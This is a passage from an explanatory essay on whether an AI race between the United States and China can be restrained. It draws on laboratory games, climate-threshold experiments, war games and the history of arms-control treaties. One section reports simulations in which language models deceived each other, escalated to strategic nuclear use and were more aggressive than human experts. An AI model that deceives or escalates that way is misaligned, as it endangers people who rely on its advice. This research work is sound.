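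The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants from the second round onward. The clearest was that people tended to play unsafe after their opponent had. The coefficient is 0.83 or 0.86 in the simpler regressions, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of unsafe play to about 70 percent, and 0.61 or 0.64 in the fuller ones. All four estimates are statistically significant. The preregistered type of regression gives each pair its own baseline. There the coefficient is only 0.28, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent, and it narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057).

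The effect in the paper's title has weaker support. In one regression, each step of lead was associated with a lower tendency to play unsafe (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), so players who were behind took more risks. The coefficient is −0.238 and not significant if the regression leaves out each player's first choice, and it is positive in the simplest versions. The significant result applies only after a round in which both players were safe. After a round in which only the player in question was unsafe, the same regression implies that players who were further ahead played unsafe slightly more often. These results are also correlations, because Fernández Domingos and Han did not assign anyone to fall behind.

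If people match their rival's haste, they may also match its caution, and the strategist's hope for reciprocity depends on this. But the experiment provides little evidence on whether fear of a disaster can stop a race, because a setback hurt only the player whose own choices had caused it. In the one-round models, the harm that can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt is shared by both sides. The players in the experiment also could not talk, sign an agreement or leave the race.

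Two strangers playing for a few pounds are an imperfect stand-in for two governments. Participants received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5, and had two minutes for each choice. A government has more to lose from an accident but also more to gain from winning, so higher stakes could make it either more or less cautious. It also decides after long arguments among officials and will have to deal with the same rival for decades. The difference between two conditions is therefore more likely to hold for governments than the rate of risk-taking in either, and the 56 percent in the table is not a forecast of how often states would cut corners.

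### Players who copy success

Han's earlier work supplied the theory behind the experiment. In a 2020 paper, *To Regulate or Not*, and several later ones, he and his colleagues modeled a population of developers who copy one another's successful strategies. The models show how unsafe development can spread even when everyone would be better off if all developed safely, and how rewards, penalties and voluntary commitments might change that.

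For the new experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han used a small version with four strategies. Some players are always safe and some are always unsafe. The others start with either a safe or an unsafe move and then repeat their opponent's last move. When players reliably copy success, the always-unsafe strategy does best at a maximum risk of 10 percent. At 60 percent, the best strategy is to start unsafe and then repeat the opponent's last move, and at 90 percent it is to start safe and then do the same.

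The version that best fits the participants' choices is much noisier. In it, a player who meets someone with 20 more points copies that person's strategy 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers adjusted it to match only three averages, one for each level of risk, so the fit is modest evidence for the theory.

Copying also describes an industry with many firms better than it describes two superpowers, because a firm can watch dozens of others succeed or fail and adopt what works. A government in a race for superintelligence has few examples to learn from, and if the winner gains a decisive advantage, the loser may have no chance to try another strategy.

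### Avoiding a shared catastrophe

Scott Barrett, the theorist of self-enforcing treaties, has also tested whether fear of a shared catastrophe can make a group cooperate. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

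When the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 each, eight out of ten avoided the catastrophe. All ten groups that knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, also avoided it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, all 20 groups failed. Members of these groups pledged slightly more than the others but then bought about half as many chips.

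The reason is that an uncertain threshold makes the last few chips worth less to a student than their price. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine students buy 15 chips each, a student who buys none saves €6 but loses €15 and some of the payments on chips. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. With the usual €0.05 payment, the buyer gets back €0.20 on a chip that costs €1. That chip is worth €2 to the group, so the students are in a prisoner's dilemma.

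How well the students have to know the threshold follows from the same arithmetic. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared narrower ranges, with ten groups in each condition:

| Possible thresholds | Value to its buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that made sure of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | decisive if the group is one short | 8 of 10 |
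| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | none |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | none |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | none |

Cooperation broke down where the value of a chip fell below its price, as the theory predicts.

People do better when they can watch each other over time. For *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play in groups of six for ten rounds. Each player could contribute up to $40, and lost 90 percent of what remained if the group's total fell short of a threshold. When players knew the threshold was $120, the average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90 percent. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, the chance was 42 percent. Even so, groups in the uncertain condition contributed $101 on average, compared with the roughly $11 a purely self-interested group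 would have contributed.

Hurlstone and colleagues also gave some groups a surprise warning halfway through. When the warning narrowed the range to $108–$132, the chance of success was 61 percent, but the improvement over 42 percent was not statistically significant. Only two of those ten groups contributed the $132 needed to guarantee safety, an average of $22 per member. A less precise warning did not help.

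A larger experiment, with 750 people in groups of five, varied how much each group had to give up. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell report that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold was half of its money, but only 64 percent did when the threshold was three-quarters. When groups knew only that the threshold lay in a wide range around that higher level, 28 percent contributed enough to reach the middle of the range. The same uncertainty made little difference at the lower level. Knowing the danger point therefore does not guarantee that a group will avoid it when doing so requires a large sacrifice, which is a reason for caution about a treaty that would demand deep restraint.

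### A danger point that nobody can locate

AI developers may face such a threshold, a level of capability beyond which they would lose control of their systems, and nobody knows where it is. The experiments suggest that governments could then agree that a catastrophe is possible, announce ambitious goals and still do too little. They also suggest that uncertainty about where the danger begins is a greater obstacle to cooperation than uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be.

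But the result depends on how large the loss is compared with the cost of avoiding it. In the 2014 study, cooperation is an equilibrium as long as the range of possible thresholds is no wider than the loss divided by the net price of an expensive chip. With a loss of €15 and a net price of €0.95, the maximum range is 15.8 chips. With a loss of €100, it would be 105 chips, so cooperation would be an equilibrium even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. These experiments did not test a loss that large. A government that expected an AI disaster to kill most of its citizens might therefore hold back even without knowing where the threshold was, provided it expected others to do the same.

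The number of players also matters, as in Olson's theory. A chip worth €0.20 to each player is worth €2 to a group of ten but only €0.40 to a pair. The experiments are therefore a better guide to an agreement among many countries than to one between the United States and China.

Other differences make AI the harder case. A student who bought no chips saved a few euros but gained no power over the rest of the group, whereas a state that races may come to dominate the states that hold back. Each player's contribution also counted equally in the threshold games. If the danger in AI comes from the most advanced system, restraint by a country far behind achieves little until it catches up, and the leader can cross the threshold alone.

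The experimenters also told every player the same range, whereas governments may disagree about whether a danger point exists at all. Better evidence could narrow that disagreement, but the experiment with 750 people suggests that it would have to be precise and arrive early. Some groups in that experiment learned halfway through that the threshold was probably much higher than they had thought. They contributed more, but only 28 percent of groups given a rough warning and 36 percent of those given a precise one reached 150 tokens, the middle of the new range.

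Negotiators could choose a line themselves, such as a limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train a system. Everyone would know where the line was, but crossing it would not necessarily cause a disaster, so fear of disaster would no longer keep states from crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar conclusion about climate and recommend that treaties include their own penalties, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did by restricting trade with countries outside it.

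### War games about AI

War gamers can bargain, lie and think of moves that the designers did not expect, whereas players in a laboratory choose from a few set options. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which teams play governments and AI developers such as Microsoft and Baidu and compete to build "radically transformative AI". Its evidence is the recollections of the three lead facilitators, who are among its authors. They answered structured questions about almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

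The facilitators saw companies promise safety to governments and then often neglect it. Players usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and when one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, but cooperation usually needed a government to impose it. Even when teams had agreed to slow down, trust was difficult and deception was common.

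These patterns don't show how likely each event is. The designers built the game around a race and meant it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so we should expect teams to race and racing to go badly. The facilitators also report that several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time. That would weaken the case for a decisive lead, but the result depends on how the rules pace research, and the pace of research is itself in dispute.

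War games are more useful for finding possibilities that a model leaves out. Few of the formal models let the losing side attack before the race is over, but players did so often enough that the facilitators became much more worried about war. The facilitators' experience also suggested a treaty term, a guarantee of autonomy for both democratic and nondemocratic governments. They came to regard this guarantee as critical, and grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory if China had given it. In the models' terms, a believable guarantee reduces the winner's advantage, because the loser no longer expects to lose its independence. The games do not show whether a real government would believe such a guarantee.

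People playing a president know that nobody will die and that no voter will punish them. They also bring their own ideas about how presidents behave. The facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Players' guesses about the Chinese leadership may be less accurate than their guesses about an American president.

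### Language models as players

Language models can play thousands of games cheaply. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,535 dangerous situations, each built on a simple game. In one, a defense minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. Each model played both sides. On average, the models reached the best joint outcome 61 percent of the time, but they differed enormously:

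| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Game theory predicts more cooperation in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, and on average the models behaved that way. But Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma. The story used to present the game also affected the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues removed it from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models followed the self-interested strategy about 91 percent of the time. Anyone using such results to forecast what governments will do would need to know which model, with which story, resembles which government.

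The benchmark is more informative about how an agreement can go wrong. The researchers described various institutions to six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately advised each side on what to do helped most, raising the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points. In Chicken, however, promises increased collisions from 6 percent to 26 percent when players exchanged messages and to 38 percent when they signed contracts. Models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve. A pledge of restraint in that game can encourage the other side to exploit it unless it also deters them.

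Longer games allow threats, bluffs and grudges. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises at King's College London between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a nuclear superpower loosely based on one of the Cold War rivals. On every turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. The program sometimes replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

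The models often deceived each other, and their threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Some reduced the level of violence, but none gave in or withdrew. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning three-quarters. One model that had seemed passive became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. This resembles the formal models in which restraint fails as the end of a race approaches, though there were only 21 games and none was about AI development.

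Payne warns that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. He cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Models that escalate more readily than experts would predict a real crisis poorly. They could still affect one, because defense ministries are exploring the use of AI for advice, and a model that never recommends backing down could make a settlement harder to reach.

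## The record of past treaties and arms control

More than 250,000 international treaties exist, and a few of them limited powerful weapons while the signatories were bitter rivals. Those few are evidence of what governments do when their security is at stake, which no laboratory game can provide. But governments choose which treaties to sign, so a treaty may succeed more because of the kind of state that joined it than because of its terms.

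### What treaties achieve on average

Steven Hoffman, a professor of law and global health at York University in Toronto, led the first attempt to combine all the quantitative research on whether treaties work. He and his colleagues published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, as coauthor Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

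Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labor. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may join human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, since breaking them has few consequences.

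Outside trade and finance, the only design choice associated with better results was an enforcement mechanism, which lets a court, committee or other authority impose a specific penalty, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for oversight, transparency and complaints made no detectable difference. Human rights treaties are a poor test of whether inspection alone could sustain an AI agreement, as it can in a stag hunt, so this result is weaker evidence against that idea than it seems. A government that tortures prisoners isn't doing so out of fear that its neighbors will torture theirs, so reassuring it about its neighbors would not change its behavior.

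Treaties among fewer than about five countries seemed to do better, according to Poirier. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies of ratification found much smaller effects than studies of signing, and studies of entry into force found none. He infers that treaties work more by changing attitudes during the negotiations than through the law that follows. Another explanation is that governments sign when they have already decided to change course, in which case the improvement would have come anyway.

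The same doubt applies to the finding about enforcement, because governments may accept penalties only for promises they already mean to keep. The averages also don't measure the size of the effects, because the researchers converted every result to a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its uncertainty. A large study of a small effect can therefore score as high as a small study of a large one. The researchers also left out bilateral treaties, including every US-Soviet agreement on missiles. *Lessons for COP30* describes the work as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly the number of treaties in the world.

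Researchers at Uppsala University have a database of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted them by oversight and found that nearly 40 percent had none. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues conclude that such agreements require mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. The count is weak evidence for that, because many of the 1990s treaties were still in force in the 2000s and governments had less need of new ones. Wan and colleagues also observe that the most durable inspections began between adversaries with no other way to detect cheating, which suggests that fear mattered more than trust.

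Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, used the same database to study why some governments sign arms control agreements but never ratify them. Treaties with more verification mechanisms had slightly fewer signatories that failed to ratify, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Intrusive inspection therefore does not appear to deter signatories from ratifying. The database cannot include governments that refused to sign because of inspections, or treaties that were never concluded for that reason, and these are the cases that matter to Coe and Vaynman.

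### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority take control of uranium mining and of every plant that could make bomb material. The authority's inspectors would travel freely, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

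The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none at the end of the year, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

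The order of steps in each plan left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its research and opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed before it could check whether anyone else was building them. Destroying every American bomb would not have made the two countries equal, because American scientists would still have known how to build more. A country leading in AI would have the same difficulty giving up its head start.

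Negotiators can reduce this problem by dividing an exchange into steps, each too small to be worth cheating on. This probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained much of the American design, so he might have refused any sequence of steps.

Ferguson draws a hopeful lesson from the same period. He says the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, but that China needs to negotiate now because it is behind in AI and vulnerable to American preemption. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it chose to race. Ferguson answers that President Truman showed great restraint while he had a nuclear monopoly, and that today's American leaders show much less. On that view, China has more to fear from staying behind without a deal than the Soviet Union did, though that fear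 could also lead it to race harder.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap the total tonnage of their largest warships, which are hard to hide, and most new construction of such ships stopped for ten years.

| | Capital ships, tons |
|---|---|
| Britain and the United States | 525,000 each |
| Japan | 315,000 |
| France and Italy | 175,000 each |

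The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and guns no larger than 16 inches. The treaty had no inspectors. Governments notified each other of new ships and got the rest of their information from naval attachés, newspapers and public budgets. The navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships, and the limits on battleship numbers held for more than a decade.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each but did not limit how many a navy could build, so the signatories competed by building more of them until a second treaty in 1930 capped the cruiser fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan. Cheating on a ship's weight was easier than cheating on the number of ships, because observers could count ships but not weigh them. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the limit by more than a thousand tons.

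Japan announced in 1934 that it would withdraw from the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato* in great secrecy, at nearly twice the old maximum weight. This did not break the treaty, although the ship is often cited as an example of cheating. The agreement failed because Japan's government had come to want a larger navy and waited for the limits to end, which better inspection would not have prevented.

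A cap on the computing power used to train AI would have the same weakness as the cap on battleships. Developers would put more effort into whatever the cap did not cover, such as more efficient training methods. Negotiators would have to expect that from the start.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is an unequal bargain. Five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

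Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure nuclear material, seal it and compare what they find with each country's records. For separated plutonium, their traditional goal is to detect a loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb, within about a month. The agency based this deadline on estimates of how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. An AI agreement would also need to compare the time it takes to detect a violation with the time a state needs to gain a dangerous capability from it.

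Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency at first checked only what governments declared. Iraq ran a secret uranium enrichment program through the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned the program's size only after Iraq lost the 1991 war. The agency's members then approved a protocol that gives inspectors broader rights, but countries may decline to join it.

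The inspectors did much better in North Korea. By 1992 their samples indicated that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. After a decade of threats, aid and negotiation, North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had caught it fourteen years before that test, but the other governments had no good answer to Iklé's question about what follows detection. They never found a response that outweighed the bomb's value to North Korea.

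President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason, because many members never wanted the bomb or relied on an ally that had one. The treaty has also restrained countries without nuclear weapons far more than those that already had them. That makes it a better model for an agreement between the United States and China to stop the most capable AI models from spreading to anyone else, as Ferguson proposes, than for an agreement to slow those two countries down.

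### The Biological Weapons Convention

The United States ended its biological weapons program in 1969, and three years later it joined the Soviet Union, Britain and others in signing a ban on all such weapons. The convention defines a forbidden weapon by its purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) argue in *The INTENT Framework* that this definition is resilient because it can cover technologies nobody had foreseen. Its weakness is that outsiders cannot see a purpose, and the same fermenter can be used for vaccines or weapons.

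Governments provided no inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that concealed a weapons program employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments understood the size of the program only in 1989, when one of its senior scientists defected to Britain.

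People usually blame Soviet violations of the Biological Weapons Convention on its lack of inspections, and they are at least partly right. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. The convention gave them no way to check, so besides failing to stop Soviet cheating, it could not have reassured a Soviet government that wanted to comply. But the size of the Soviet program, and how soon after the signing it began, suggest that the Soviet military wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did.

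The Soviet Union gained no decisive lead by breaching the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials had concluded that a nuclear power had little use for biological weapons, so they saw little risk in accepting an unverified promise. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power would see much more risk in accepting such a promise about AI.

Diplomats later drafted a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that visits would expose commercial and biodefense secrets without catching determined cheats. This is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspectors learn too much about other things and too little about compliance.

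### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were common in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. Each country would have liked the others to stop making CFCs while it continued. According to Jehn (2026), many economists believed that nobody could solve such a collective action problem internationally. Then in 1985 scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer, much larger than expected, and the urgency helped bring about an agreement two years later.

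The first version of the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the agreement. Since 1990 a fund financed by rich countries has paid the extra costs of compliance for poorer ones, which also received more time to comply.

A small example shows how these terms change a country's incentives. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 5, and that its own contribution to the ozone layer benefits it by only 1. It stays out, whatever the others do. Now suppose the fund pays it 2, and exclusion from trade costs it 3 if all its trading partners have joined, and proportionally less if only some have. Leaving aside the trade penalty, joining now costs it a net 2, so it joins once more than two-thirds of its trading partners have.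 The terms have turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each new member makes joining more attractive to the next.

Governments report their own production and trade, and scientists sample the air as an independent check. Russia and several of its neighbors missed the 1996 deadline, and the other members responded mainly with money and new timetables, as Chayes and Chayes would have advised. A more serious breach came after 2012, when emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 began to rise. Scientists reported the rise in 2018 and traced a large part of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell back within about a year. The world has phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*.

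The Montreal Protocol shows that rival governments can overcome free riding, even when private companies make the product. But DuPont, the leading manufacturer of CFCs, expected to sell substitutes, and consumers hardly noticed the change, whereas nobody has a substitute for frontier AI. The Paris Agreement on climate change, which has no trade penalties, has held together less well. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes that the latest American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026.

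### Missile limits, from 1972 to 2026

The first US-Soviet agreements on nuclear missiles, signed in 1972, capped the number of launchers and severely restricted missile defenses. Neither side allowed inspectors into its bases. Instead, each monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what they were meant to monitor. Satellite images showed how many silos each side had, but not how many warheads each missile carried, so both sides fitted more warheads and the arsenals kept growing. The competition had moved to weapons the agreements did not limit, as it had with cruisers in the 1920s.

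Later agreements went further. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated 2,692 missiles, and inspectors were stationed outside one missile plant in each country. New START, in force from 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections of the other's forces a year. By Ferguson's count, the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,300 now. The end of the Cold War explains much of the decline, though the treaties gave each side some assurance that the other was reducing too.

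The Soviet Union and Russia broke some of these limits. American satellites spotted an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and tore the radar down. The United States also accused Russia of developing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, and left the INF Treaty over it in 2019. By the American account, Russia began flight tests in 2008, after the right to inspect under that treaty had ended in 2001.

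New START expired in February 2026, but not because of secret cheating. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would stay within the limits. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, that Washington had wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two governments were no longer discussing the subject.

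China has little reason to join the United States and Russia in a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. It has just over 600 warheads, while the other two are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A common ceiling would either let China expand its arsenal enormously or require enormous cuts from the other two, and a freeze would keep China in third place. The three presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

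### Would China sign and cheat?

Skeptics read this history as a warning. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy in July, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say China favors AI arms control for two reasons. They say it is behind and gains by slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up, and that it "intends to cheat". In their view, China knows that American courts would hold American companies to the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored them. They compare this expected cheating with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War and with Soviet conduct in the Cold War.

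They are right that an American laboratory with a secret project would have to worry about employees, journalists and judges more than a Chinese one would. A pause based only on promises would therefore bind the United States more tightly than China. The Soviet biological weapons program is a stronger example of this danger than either of theirs.

Dodge and Hochberg themselves write that the other powers knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond, so better detection would not have helped. The victors had also imposed that treaty on a defeated country, whereas China would have to agree to any limits on AI. Dodge and Hochberg rely on trade agreements for China's own record. China has never accepted numerical limits on its nuclear arsenal, so it has no history of breaking them.

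The CFC-11 episode offers some evidence both for and against Chinese compliance with treaties. For years, factories in China apparently broke a treaty that their government had ratified. But emissions dropped soon after foreign scientists exposed them, as one would expect if the authorities cared about being caught.

Defenders of arms control can reply to the skeptics that rivals have often kept to limits the other side could check. The Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale where nobody could inspect it, but broadly kept to the numbers of launchers that satellites could count. This pattern is real, but inspection may not explain all of it, because a government that already intends to comply has less reason to refuse inspection. Iraq and North Korea both cheated even under a treaty with inspections.

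The known breaches also lasted a long time before anyone else found out:

| Breach | Began | Discovered | Means of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | about 1973 | 1989 | A defector |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | early 1980s | 1991 | Inspections after a lost war |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | about 1979 | 1983 | Satellites |
| 9M729 missile | 2008, by the US account | 2013 at the latest | US intelligence |
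| CFC-11 | after 2012 | 2018 | Air samples |

A list like this leaves out breaches that nobody has discovered and those that governments decided against because they expected to be caught. Detection lags of four to sixteen years are still far too long if a lead of months could decide an AI race. The other parties could tolerate slow detection in these cases because none of the breaches allowed the violator to disarm them.

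Dodge and Hochberg also argue that limits on AI cannot be verified, since the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. That is a good objection to a ban on military uses. They extend it to computing power, but their own alternative, denying China advanced chips and the tools to make them, also requires someone to know where the chips go. They concede that smuggling and rented computing already get around the controls. Denial does have one advantage over a treaty, since a few allied companies can refuse to sell without Beijing's agreement. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of the article, from ideas that came up in a conversation with one of them, so it should be judged as an argument and not as expert testimony.

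If those who distrust Beijing's motives are right, China would welcome a treaty without verification and refuse one with intrusive verification. Washington could test this by proposing the second kind, and it would lose little if China refused.

### Arguing from famous cases

Both camps reason from a few well-known treaties. Erath's *From Crossbows to Nuclear Weapons* describes a pope's failed attempt to ban the crossbow around 1096. Arms Control Wonk (2012) complained that critics of nuclear arms control constantly bring up the failed agreements of the 1920s, which tried to restrain usable weapons without addressing the reasons for war.

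Treaties that collapse before a world war are easier to remember than treaties that work, because little happens when a treaty works. If 60 of 100 treaties succeed, and people remember 40 percent of the failures but only 10 percent of the successes, they will remember 16 failures and 6 successes and conclude that treaties work about a quarter of the time. The bias can also favor treaties, because diplomats write up the agreements they reached more often than the talks they abandoned.

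Famous cases are also less independent than they look. The same few governments broke or abandoned the naval limits, the Versailles restrictions and the 1928 pact renouncing war in the same decade, so these are closer to one failure than three. The successful missile treaties likewise all involve the same two countries.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers restrained the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The strength of this evidence depends on how often they seriously tried. If they tried three times and failed each time, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 63 percent, since at that rate three failures in a row would happen 5 percent of the time. Ten failures would lower that ceiling to 26 percent. Nobody can list ten serious attempts, and historians can argue about whether the Baruch Plan counts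 as one.

### Where AI differs

AI is more thoroughly dual-use than nuclear technology, as Vaynman and Volpe stress. Negotiators could try to limit the most capable systems whatever their purpose, but governments would then have to give up medical and economic benefits as well, which the missile treaties never required.

AI also changes faster than any technology that past treaties covered. The 1972 missile agreements took two and a half years to negotiate, and New START kept the same limits for its fifteen years. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a cap on computing power would have to fall to a thirty-second of its original level within five years to stay as strict. The Montreal Protocol offers a precedent for such adjustments, since its members can tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list without ratifying a new treaty.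 For autonomous weapons, Wan and colleagues suggest copying the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which a coalition negotiated with a two-year deadline and no vetoes. The ban gained 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and an agreement without the two leading AI powers would not slow the race between them.

Most past arms control applied to armies and state factories, whereas private companies build frontier AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that companies, unlike armies, can move to a country with laxer rules, and they cite Meta's decision to withhold a model from the European Union. Relocation is a serious problem for a single country's regulations but a smaller one for an agreement between the United States and China, because few other places have the chips and electricity a large laboratory would need.

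The INF Treaty let inspectors watch crews burn, crush or blow up missiles, so they could confirm that the missiles were destroyed. No inspector could certify that a dangerous AI model no longer exists, because a trained model is a file. Its owner can delete it in front of witnesses and keep a copy on a portable drive, and a thief can copy it without the owner losing anything. Limits on the chips and data centers needed to train new models would be closer to what past arms control has achieved, but they would have to be in place before the training was finished.

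## Engineering studies: could a breach be detected?

Limits on chips and data centers work only if outsiders can find the chips and tell what they are used for. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps. They often count chips as multiples of Nvidia's H100, an AI processor. A well-run H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 1,000 of them need about twelve days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Negotiators can use these figures to translate a limit on training into things an inspector could look for, such as a building of a certain size or an unusual electricity bill.

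Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty on this basis in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

### What an inspector could observe

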